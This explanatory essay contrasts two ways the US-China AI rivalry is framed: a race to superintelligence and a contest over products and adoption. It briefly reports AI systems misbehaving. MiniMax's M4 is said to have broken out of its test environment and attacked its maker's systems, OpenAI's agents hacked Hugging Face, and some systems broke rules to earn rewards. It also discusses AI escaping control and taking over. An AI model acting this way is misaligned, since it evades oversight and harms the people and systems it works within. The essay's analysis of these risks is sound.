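# How the US-China AI rivalry is presented to the public: a race to superintelligence or a contest over useful products

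## Two ways of describing the same rivalry

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and journalists, officials, companies and authors describe their rivalry in two main ways. Some present it as a race to superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans that would give its owner lasting dominance over every rival. Others present it as a contest over products, users and market share, won by the country whose firms and public services use AI the most. The two descriptions can give readers different ideas of what is at stake, who is ahead and what governments should do.

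MiniMax's M4 model, launched on 3 December 2026, fits either description. The Shanghai company designed it to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, instead of the advanced American chips whose sale to China the US government restricts. A writer who sees a race to superintelligence could report that a Chinese laboratory with limited access to the best chips has built a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked its maker's systems, and that China is a step closer to a machine nobody could match. A writer who sees a commercial contest could report that a Chinese software company is selling a model whose output costs 69% less than that of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and that the company's shares rose by as much as 48% the day after the launch.

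Apart from the remark about the step closer, everything in both versions comes from a single article, Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The difference lies in what each writer leaves out. The race version omits the prices, and it omits MiniMax's admission that M4 lags well behind the best models outside China. It also has no room for the independent evaluator Vals AI, which placed M4 15th among 45 systems, as Infobae reported in *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026). The commercial version omits the break-out. It omits, too, MiniMax's statement that M4 found many unknown flaws in widely used software, for which reason the company weakened the public version and will offer a separate cybersecurity edition only to approved research institutions. (Most of this rests on MiniMax's word.)

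Much coverage fits neither version neatly. In *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times presented the launch of M4 mainly as a story of national self-reliance in computing. It cited a speed test in which M4 on a Huawei chip kept pace with smaller models on Nvidia's far more powerful GB300. Mediasat reported that M4 on the Huawei chip had three times the total output of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, on the Nvidia chip, but cautioned that the two were running different models, so the test cannot rank the chips. Self-reliance matters both to people who expect a race to superintelligence and to people who expect a long commercial contest, so a story about it need not take a side.

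### Frames and framing effects

Public opinion researchers call such a description a frame, meaning a way of presenting a subject that selects some of its features and so suggests what the problem is and what people should do about it. This definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). A framing effect is the change in people's opinions that a frame causes. In a 2007 review, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman added that this change is sometimes large even though the change in presentation is often small. Scholars do not all use these terms the same way. Druckman (2001) complained that those who study social movements, bargaining, juries and the media seldom define frames precisely or consistently.

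Chong and Druckman explain how a frame could work with a simple model of an attitude:

attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here *v* is how favourably a person judges something on one consideration, *w* is the weight they give that consideration, and the sum runs over all the considerations that come to mind. Suppose a reader is deciding what she thinks of a law that requires companies to test powerful AI models before release. She rates it +3 for preventing accidents and −2 for slowing American companies down. After a news story about an AI system that escaped control, she gives accidents a weight of 0.7 and delay a weight of 0.3, so her attitude is 2.1 − 0.6 = +1.5. After a story about Chinese progress, the weights swap, and her attitude is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5. She now opposes the law, although she has not changed her mind about what it would do. The numbers are invented, and only an experiment can show whether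 stories about China shift real readers' weights by nearly this much.

The two stories in the example stress different considerations, so they are a case of emphasis framing. Equivalence framing is narrower, because the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. The classic case is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They told subjects that a disease would kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same programmes described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option.

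Journalists rarely change only the wording of a fact. *Framing Theory*, a research overview, notes that emphasis frames are closer to real news coverage because they bring in what Chong and Druckman called "qualitatively different yet potentially relevant considerations". Nearly all the framing of the US-China rivalry is emphasis framing. "A race to superintelligence" and "a contest over products" are different claims about what matters, and one of them may be closer to the truth. This affects how to interpret the research. Someone who answers the disease question differently when only the wording changes is being inconsistent, but someone who thinks differently about AI policy after reading about runaway systems may be responding rationally to a consideration she had overlooked.

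The White House now writes "super intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence", which is the nearest thing to an equivalence frame in this rivalry. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that US President Donald Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Both terms refer to the same technology, but a reader who sees "super intelligence" in an official text could take it to mean the superhuman system of the race framing.

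### The terms that both sides use

In its older, narrower sense, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, usually meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Writers on the rivalry often treat the two as one goal. *China is running multiple AI races*, published by the think tank Brookings, describes an American obsession with the "race to AGI", while others say the same race ends in superintelligence. The choice of term matters because a machine that equals a competent professional would be valuable but would not give its owner control of the world.

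Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, a group that changes every few months. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the evaluator Artificial Analysis's intelligence ranking in July 2026, behind one model each from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Xinhua has an interest in the result, but the ranking comes from outside China.

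Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers it acquires in training) and run it on their own machines. Most leading American models are closed, so customers reach them through the developer's own service and pay by use or by subscription. Chinese officials and companies, like many Western writers, usually call open-weight models "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) explained that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights, whereas in ordinary software it means that the source code is public. M4 was not yet open-weight at its launch, but MiniMax said it hoped to publish the weights within weeks, after safety reviews.

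Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households. A country's companies can build the best AI models while its hospitals and factories make little use of them. The two framings differ largely over whether a lead in building models is worth more than a lead in diffusion.

Export controls are the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The controls also affect product design. MiniMax said its biggest constraint was high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that is scarce in China, so its engineers built M4 to store as little data in it as possible.

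### The two framings side by side

The table sets out each framing in its pure form. Few writers hold to every line of a column.

| | Superintelligence-race framing | Application framing |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | Lasting dominance over all rivals | Revenue, market share and a more productive economy |
| The finish line | The arrival of the first superintelligence (for some writers, of AGI) | None: customers can change supplier at any time |
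| The time horizon | A few years, with a last stretch of perhaps weeks or hours | As long as firms and public services take to adopt the technology |
| The contestants | A few frontier laboratories and the two governments | Model developers, chip and device makers, cloud providers, and the organisations that adopt AI |
| The measure of who is ahead | Test scores of the best models; computing power | Users, downloads, prices, sales, and the share of firms that use AI |
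| The risks in view | Loss of control over AI; a rival's dominance; attacks by or with AI | Job losses; dependence on foreign suppliers; investment that never pays off |

The most important difference between the two descriptions is whether the rivalry has a finish line. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the metaphor implies an end point, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. People who believe in such an edge call it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who would prefer the two countries to talk of winning "the AI future", which includes both building good models and spreading their use. Without a finish line, the other entries in the race column are much less persuasive. A lead of a few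 months, for example, matters much less in a contest that goes on for decades than in one that ends when somebody crosses a line.

The same product can be behind in one framing and ahead in the other. In the race to superintelligence, M4 is a follower, by MiniMax's own account. In the contest over useful products, it is a strong entrant. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, calculated that its output costs 31% less than that of Alibaba's Qwen4 Max and 26% less than that of Zhipu's GLM-5.4, both Chinese rivals, and the gap with OpenAI is larger. Lea also expected American models to widen their lead, Mediasat reported, which is consistent with his findings on price. A low price does not prove adoption either, because buyers may still pay more for a better model.

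The word "race" does not reliably show which framing a writer has in mind. The Brookings piece has the word in its title, but the races it attributes to China are over efficiency, adoption and building AI into cars, phones and robots, all of which fit the framing of a contest over useful products. At the White House in September 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping described the economic competition as a race in which each country tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Anyone who counts newspaper mentions of an "AI race" will therefore include both framings, and must read further into each article to tell them apart.

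A single story can present the two governments as both competing and cooperating. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* opens with them racing to dominate the next generation of AI and, in the next sentence, trying to set up a hotline in case a system goes dangerously wrong. Both fit the description of the rivalry as a race to superintelligence, because a government that expects a superhuman machine has a reason to hurry but also a reason to talk to its rival.

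### A short timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes a national AI plan, with 2030 as the target date for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT to the public.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the US AI Action Plan, under the title *Winning the Race*.
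- August 2025: The State Council publishes the AI+ initiative, a programme for putting AI to use across industries and public services.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, at a summit in Beijing, agree to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, as TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.
- September 2026: After a summit in Washington the two governments announce the dialogue, for which they use different names, and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
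- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the account of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

The summits of 2026 followed talks in Switzerland in 2024 that went badly, partly because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, based on accounts from four attendees, that the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese dismissed it as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another effort to hold China back. By May 2026, officials were describing alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually capable of cyberattacks, and in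 Shenzhen that November Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) reports that the dispute over chips was still unresolved at the time.

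## The argument that the first to superintelligence rules the world

Writers who see the rivalry as a race to superintelligence rely on a chain of claims that few of them set out in full. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is near. (Empirical: a forecast about technology.)
2. Once AGI exists, AI speeds up its own improvement. (Empirical.)
3. This acceleration turns a small lead into a decisive one. (Empirical, though it also depends on whether rivals can copy or steal the leader's work.)
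4. A country with a decisive lead can dominate all its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. (Strategic: it depends on how the rivals respond.)
5. China is racing for the same prize. (Empirical: a claim about what China wants and does.)
6. Therefore, whatever slows the United States down is dangerous. (Strategic: the conclusion.)

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. They identify a further premise that the list lacks, namely that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to control it. People who expect equally fast progress but reject that premise hold what the paper calls the extinction doctrine, and they think humanity will probably die out or lose its power for good. There is also a replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks without upsetting the balance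 of power between countries. It is the closest of these views to the application framing. (One of the paper's authors, Andrea Miotti, has elsewhere called for restrictions on developing superintelligence.)

Specialists disagree widely about how near AGI is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. More than half also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many forecasts have become shorter since. By contrast, the political scientist Jon Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). But he sets a high standard for AGI, requiring a single system that exceeds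 human abilities in every area, including the judgement about goals and values that he thinks machines lack.

### From Putin's remark to "AI 2027"

The phrase about ruling the world comes from the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017 he opened the school year with a lesson in Yaroslavl that pupils across the country could watch online, and told them that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, quoted this translation from the state-funded broadcaster RT. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) has a slightly different translation that also uses "ruler".

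However, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the phrase as "the leader in the world", taken from a newspaper commentary. The difference from "ruler" matters because a country can lead the world without ruling it. The official English transcript, the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains only Putin's opening remarks, so it cannot settle which wording is right. "Ruler" has better support, since two news organisations used it in differently worded translations.

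In either version, Putin was talking about leadership in AI, not about the first superintelligence, and he also warned against anyone gaining a monopoly. The Associated Press nevertheless began its report by saying that whoever reached a breakthrough would come to dominate the world, which suggests a race with a finish line more than Putin's words did. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics, though Putin did not explain how AI could make anyone ruler of the world.

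The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dan Wang, in the letter that the Lowy Institute quoted, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom, who defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Wang describes two ways of gaining it. A superintelligence could cripple an enemy's command and control with cyberattacks, or it could keep improving itself until its owner had a scientific lead that nobody could close. Bostrom also uses the word "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. That agency could be a government or a machine.

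In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a programme for the United States in his essay series "Situational Awareness". He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI then improved itself quickly. He thought nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Amadori and colleagues also quote his plan for the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its spread and rules on its safety. Later that year, a US congressional commission recommended a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

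Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, would use its lead in AI to secure a lasting military and economic advantage over autocracies. Amodei called the hoped-for outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He wrote that this could happen if democracies did everything right. Aschenbrenner expected China to be a formidable opponent. Amadori and colleagues point out that people with such views recommend racing to improve the odds of success and do not promise victory.

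"AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, applies the same premises to the near future. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They believe they must keep developing more capable systems or lose catastrophically to China, although they also worry about AI systems "going rogue". The scenario has two endings. In "Race", a superintelligent AI takes over and humanity dies out, except for a few people whom it keeps like pets. In "Slowdown", safety measures lead to an AI that makes life wonderful in almost every way. Lindsay regards the scenario as science fiction that seems exact only because it attaches numbers to dubious assumptions. Even taken at face value, it gives little reason to race, because racing leads to the AI takeover.

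### What a six-month lead is worth

How much could a lead of six months matter? The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the capability of the leading country's best AI doubles every four months, and the rival follows the same path six months behind. If the pace never changes, the leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

After ten years of steady doubling, the leader is still 2.8 times ahead.

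Now suppose that AI helps to build better AI, so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The leader's doublings take 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.56, and so on. An endless series of such doublings fits into a finite time:

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

In theory, the leader's capability grows without limit as month 20 approaches. By then the rival has had only 14 months on the same path, enough for about 5.4 doublings, which bring it to about 42 times its starting level. Steady doubling would have brought it to only about 11 times that level, so the acceleration helps the rival too, but still leaves it too far behind the leader to catch up.

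Progress could also slow, for example because the easy improvements come first. The table adds a case in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Each entry in the table shows how many times more capable the leader is than the rival.

| Time since the leader's start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 20% quicker | Each doubling 20% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
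| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 74 | 1.9 |

The rival is six months behind throughout the table, but the amount of progress made in six months varies. The argument therefore depends on acceleration, and being first is not enough. Discussions of the subject are often unclear on this point. Amadori and colleagues, for instance, write that once AI does its own research, "exponentially compounding" progress would make any gap grow over time. Under steady doubling, which is already exponential, the gap grows in absolute terms while the ratio stays the same. An insurmountable lead requires faster-than-exponential growth.

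No technology improves without limit. At some point a shortage of chips or electricity would slow the leader, and the rival could reach the same limit six months later. AI might ease such shortages by designing better chips, as supporters of the argument expect, but that would only raise the limit. The leader would therefore have only months to use its advantage. According to Amadori and colleagues, using it would mean forcing every other country to stop its AI programme, by threat or by war.

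The example also treats capability as a number, an assumption that helps the argument. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that progress that looks exponential on one scale may look like a straight line on another, so a claim of explosive growth depends partly on the choice of scale. Everitt and colleagues summarise his objections and find them far from conclusive. Still, a model that scores 74 times higher on some test would not necessarily be 74 times better at winning a war.

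### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Current practice gives some support to the case for acceleration. Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are "arguably" visible, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do post-training, the work of refining a model after its initial training. In late 2025 Lindsay, a sceptic, also noted that developers at Anthropic were using the company's Claude models to help write software for new versions of Claude. But he called removing humans from the process "a big if".

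Some in the industry say, with reservations, that the rapid climb to superintelligence has begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "the takeoff has started", but added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be.

The use of AI in research does not show that each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. Coding agents can speed up writing the software for an experiment, but researchers still have to wait for chips to run it, and people still decide which experiments are worth running. Faster progress could also come from larger budgets. Rendall and colleagues point out that better AI attracts more investment, which pays for more computing power and more researchers, and progress that depends on ever larger budgets would slow when the budgets stopped growing. To confirm the premise, researchers would have to show that the time between equal improvements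 is shrinking because of AI's own work.

### Objections to the decisive lead

A rival close behind might catch up before the leader could exploit its advantage. Dan Wang expects China to do so, as its laboratories trail the American ones but not by years. He argues that unless the advantage is decisive at once, the United States may be unable to keep superintelligence to itself, just as it could not keep the atomic bomb. Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He wrote in 2026 that the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. He cites no source for that figure, and MiniMax has admitted that M4 lags well behind the best foreign models, which suggests that the figure does not hold for every Chinese company.

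Supporters of the argument can reply that a lead of a few months is enough if progress accelerates. In the worked example, a rival two and a half months behind would still face a leader 12 times more capable at month 18, instead of 74 times. The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weaker than it looks, because early bombs did not design their successors. Sam Roggeveen, however, writes in a Lowy Institute article that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second or even fourth made much difference in the Cold War. On that view, the value of a lead depends on whether the two countries are already in a fight for survival.

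Anthropic made a testable version of this claim in a pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Graylin describes a very different market, in which the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025, according to usage data from the coding tool Cursor. The data are evidence against the prediction but don't refute it, because popularity with programmers is not the same as capability and the prediction was about the years after 2026.

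A follower could catch up by stealing the leader's model. Graylin argues that software and know-how, unlike large amounts of fissile material, are almost impossible to secure, and he points to reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Rendall and colleagues mention other writers who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But the thief would need enough chips to run the stolen model, and would have to keep stealing if the leader's AI were improving quickly, because last month's model might already be obsolete. If superintelligence is easy to steal, one country is less likely to dominate, but many governments and criminals may end up with it.

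The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a decisive lead in AI would overcome nuclear weapons. Some writers fear that a superintelligence could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that the other side could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the attacker needs almost complete success and could lose several cities if a few warheads got through.

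Rendall and colleagues offer two replies to Fearon. They suggest that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a reason for modesty about Fearon's conclusion, but equally about Aschenbrenner's interceptors. Their second reply is stronger. A government that merely fears losing its deterrent may be quick to use its weapons in a crisis, so the fear could start a war even if Fearon is right about the technology.

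Turning an invention into power also takes time. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and integration. Graylin writes that the US military can take over 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work. He cites reports that planners of the recent operations in Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If a military is 20 months behind its own country's laboratories, it gains little from their six-month lead over China's.

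A government that believed it had only months to act could skip the approvals. Cyberattacks need no new factories, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories for everything else. Graylin replies that such a government would be using an untested system in an all-out surprise attack on China, and that devastating retaliation would follow. Domination is still possible despite these delays, but it would require more acceleration, since the leader must finish designing, building and deploying its weapons before the follower catches up.

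### Rule by a state or rule by a machine

In this argument, "ruling the world" can mean that a state rules by means of an AI that obeys it, or that an AI rules with no state in charge. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations, in which no authority stands above governments, with a hierarchy. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, they write, it "might itself become the hierarch".

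The two meanings support opposite policies. Countries have a reason to race if the first to build superintelligence would rule the rest. If the AI itself would rule, they have a reason for restraint, because it makes little difference to Americans whether the AI that displaces their government was built in America or China. Speed is then harmful if it leaves less time to make the AI safe.

Most governments would have to weigh both possibilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful United States faces a 5% chance of a loss of control and a 40% chance that China wins. Racing changes both risks to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is better, because the total chance of disaster falls from 45% to 40%. If losing control is twice as bad as losing to China, restraint is better, because counting the risk of losing control twice gives a total of 50 for restraint and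 60 for racing. Much of the dispute over racing is about these probabilities and how bad each outcome would be, and nobody can measure either yet.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials could make this calculation badly. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning would lead governments to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

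Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, ending up in a war, and humanity losing control of AI. They spend little time on the first, since a race has at most one winner and it might not be the United States.

War could start in several ways. A race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could believe it was stronger and expect to win. A government that saw its rival's AI suddenly improving itself might attack before it was too late. The dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could set off the fighting. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and the United States and China both have nuclear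 weapons, which makes an attack on data centres extremely risky.

The danger of losing control is the least familiar of the three, and the paper considers it potentially the worst. It argues that unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI, so competitors have a reason to cut corners. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Even if most developers were careful, the least careful one could decide the outcome for everybody. The paper cites evidence that the problem has begun, including investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and other cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn a reward in training or testing. Breaking rules for a better score is still a long way from seizing power. The paper accepts that none of its scenarios is certain,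 and quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

Aschenbrenner's answer to the worry about safety was that the United States should build up "a healthy lead" and then use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that an American government would care enough about safety to give up some of its lead, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. Victory would not remove the threat of lasting tyranny that worried Aschenbrenner either, since a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

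Another difficulty is that acceleration may greatly increase the leader's advantage in capability without giving it more time for caution. In the worked example, the accelerating leader is 74 times more capable than its rival at month 18, but if it stops then to work on safety, the rival reaches the same level in six months. To gain more time, the leader would also have to slow the rival, by force or by agreement.

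Rendall and colleagues favour agreement between governments. They would begin with cooperation on safety research, which they think could succeed even if governments fail to agree on limits. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. They point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

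## The argument that the contest is over products and adoption

If progress in AI does not accelerate, or if rivals always catch up within months, being first to build a powerful model brings little lasting power. Most of the gain then goes to whoever puts such models to use. Writers who take this view make four versions of the argument, which differ on what winning would mean.

| Version | What counts as winning | How to measure it |
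|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Having the apps and devices that most people choose | Downloads, weekly or monthly users, prices |
| Diffusion through the economy | Faster productivity growth over decades | Share of firms and workers using AI; output per worker |
| The American technology stack | The rest of the world runs on American chips, models and applications | Share of the world's AI computing power or AI use |
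| AI as normal technology | Nobody wins outright; a society does well if it uses AI productively and copes with the harm | Hours of use, the tasks involved, and the results |

If a hospital in Brazil drafted its discharge letters with a Chinese open-weight model running on American chips, it would not appear in any count of app users. In a contest between technology stacks, China would score for the model and the United States for the chips, while in a contest over diffusion, Brazil would gain. Someone who regards AI as normal technology would first ask whether the letters are accurate and whether the model saves doctors time.

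### Consumer products

An early popular version of the argument is *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China. Lee thought that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had been the great discovery, and that the task now was to turn it into products. He called this a shift from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. He argued that the shift would help China because elite researchers, most of whom were in the United States, would matter less than plentiful data, tough entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government, all of which he thought China had.

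Lee, an investor, estimated that the United States and China were level in AI for internet services in 2018 and that China would lead 60–40 within five years. In AI for business, such as software that assesses loans, he expected the American lead to shrink from 90–10 to 70–30.

Discovery mattered more than Lee expected. ChatGPT came out four years after the book, and American laboratories led the research on large language models that made it possible. Lee had written that another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning could upset his forecast. His more recent argument allows for breakthroughs. He said in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, published in May 2025, that China will already have the apps, search engines, agents and devices in place by the time AGI arrives, and that Western competitors will then struggle to win over the users and match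 the data those products have gathered.

The user figures for the leading products are hard to compare because they measure different things. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. QuestMobile, a Chinese data company, counted 157 million monthly users in August 2025 for Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Alibaba reported over 10 million downloads of its Qwen app in the week after its launch in November. Weekly counts leave out people who use a product less often, and many people who download an app soon stop using it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it competes directly with the Chinese apps only in other countries.

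Even a good count of users is weak evidence of what they do. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They also criticised a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They argued that such early growth comes from curious people trying something new, and a year later the total had apparently only doubled.

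Chinese companies are also building AI agents into phones. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a 3,499 yuan (about $500) phone with a Doubao assistant that can open apps, order food and book tickets. Brookings reports that such phones have already had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat. Huawei avoids some of this trouble by working with app developers, whose own agents interact with the phone's agent. A better model would not solve the access problem, because even a capable agent cannot book a ticket if the ticketing app's owner blocks it.

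### Diffusion through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that broad adoption of general-purpose technologies matters more to a country's rise than dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits of being first, which is the usual explanation. Wellisz (2024) explains his argument in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving and have uses in many sectors.

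One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. He stresses the machine tool, a powered machine that cuts metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. British engineers had built many of the early machine tools, so invention alone cannot explain the American rise. The United States also did not dominate synthetic dyes, the most scientific industry of the time. German companies made the great majority of the world's supply before the First World War.

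American manufacturers did better at spreading the technology. They took it from guns to sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars. Each industry had to redesign its products and reorganise its workshops, which took decades. This work depended more on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. American colleges and technical institutes trained these engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standards for things like screw threads, so a method that worked in one factory could work in the next. Ding calls such institutions "skill infrastructure". Productivity then rose across much of the economy, and over several decades the faster growth made the United States the leading industrial power. The larger economy could then pay for larger armed forces.

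A country can gain more from a modest productivity increase across much of its economy than from a large one in a single industry. In a hypothetical example, a country that raises productivity by 50% in an industry that makes up 4% of its economy increases its total output by 2%. A rival that raises productivity by only 10%, but across 60% of its economy, increases its total output by 6%.

Ding's theory may not hold for AI. It rests on a handful of industrial revolutions, each of which has other possible explanations, such as America's size and natural resources. AI might also do some of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. If a model can redesign a company's software and train its staff, a country may need fewer engineers to spread AI. The theory also barely covers technology that improves itself. A country with 74 times its rival's capability, as in the previous section's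 worked example, would not have to wait decades for the benefits.

People who cite Ding to show that China is winning have misread him. He concluded that the United States was better placed to spread AI, because its computer scientists and AI specialists are better distributed across the economy. He repeated in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that he had argued in a 2023 paper that China does much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest.

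Surveys of AI adoption contradict each other. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three:

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025: AI use overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

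The SAS survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. In Microsoft's figures, the United States leads per head, but China has more working-age users, about 150 million compared with 58 million. The total might matter to a company hoping to learn from its users' data, but Ding's theory is about how thoroughly an economy adopts a technology, so the percentages matter more for his argument. None of the three surveys measures productivity, which the theory ultimately predicts.

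The Economist cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise American output by 5.6% over ten years and Chinese output by 3.5%. The gap is mainly because China has a relatively small services sector, so even rapid adoption in its factories would raise total output by a limited amount. The estimate supports Ding's view of who is ahead, but it is a forecast and depends on where in the economy AI turns out to be useful.

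### Market share for the American technology stack

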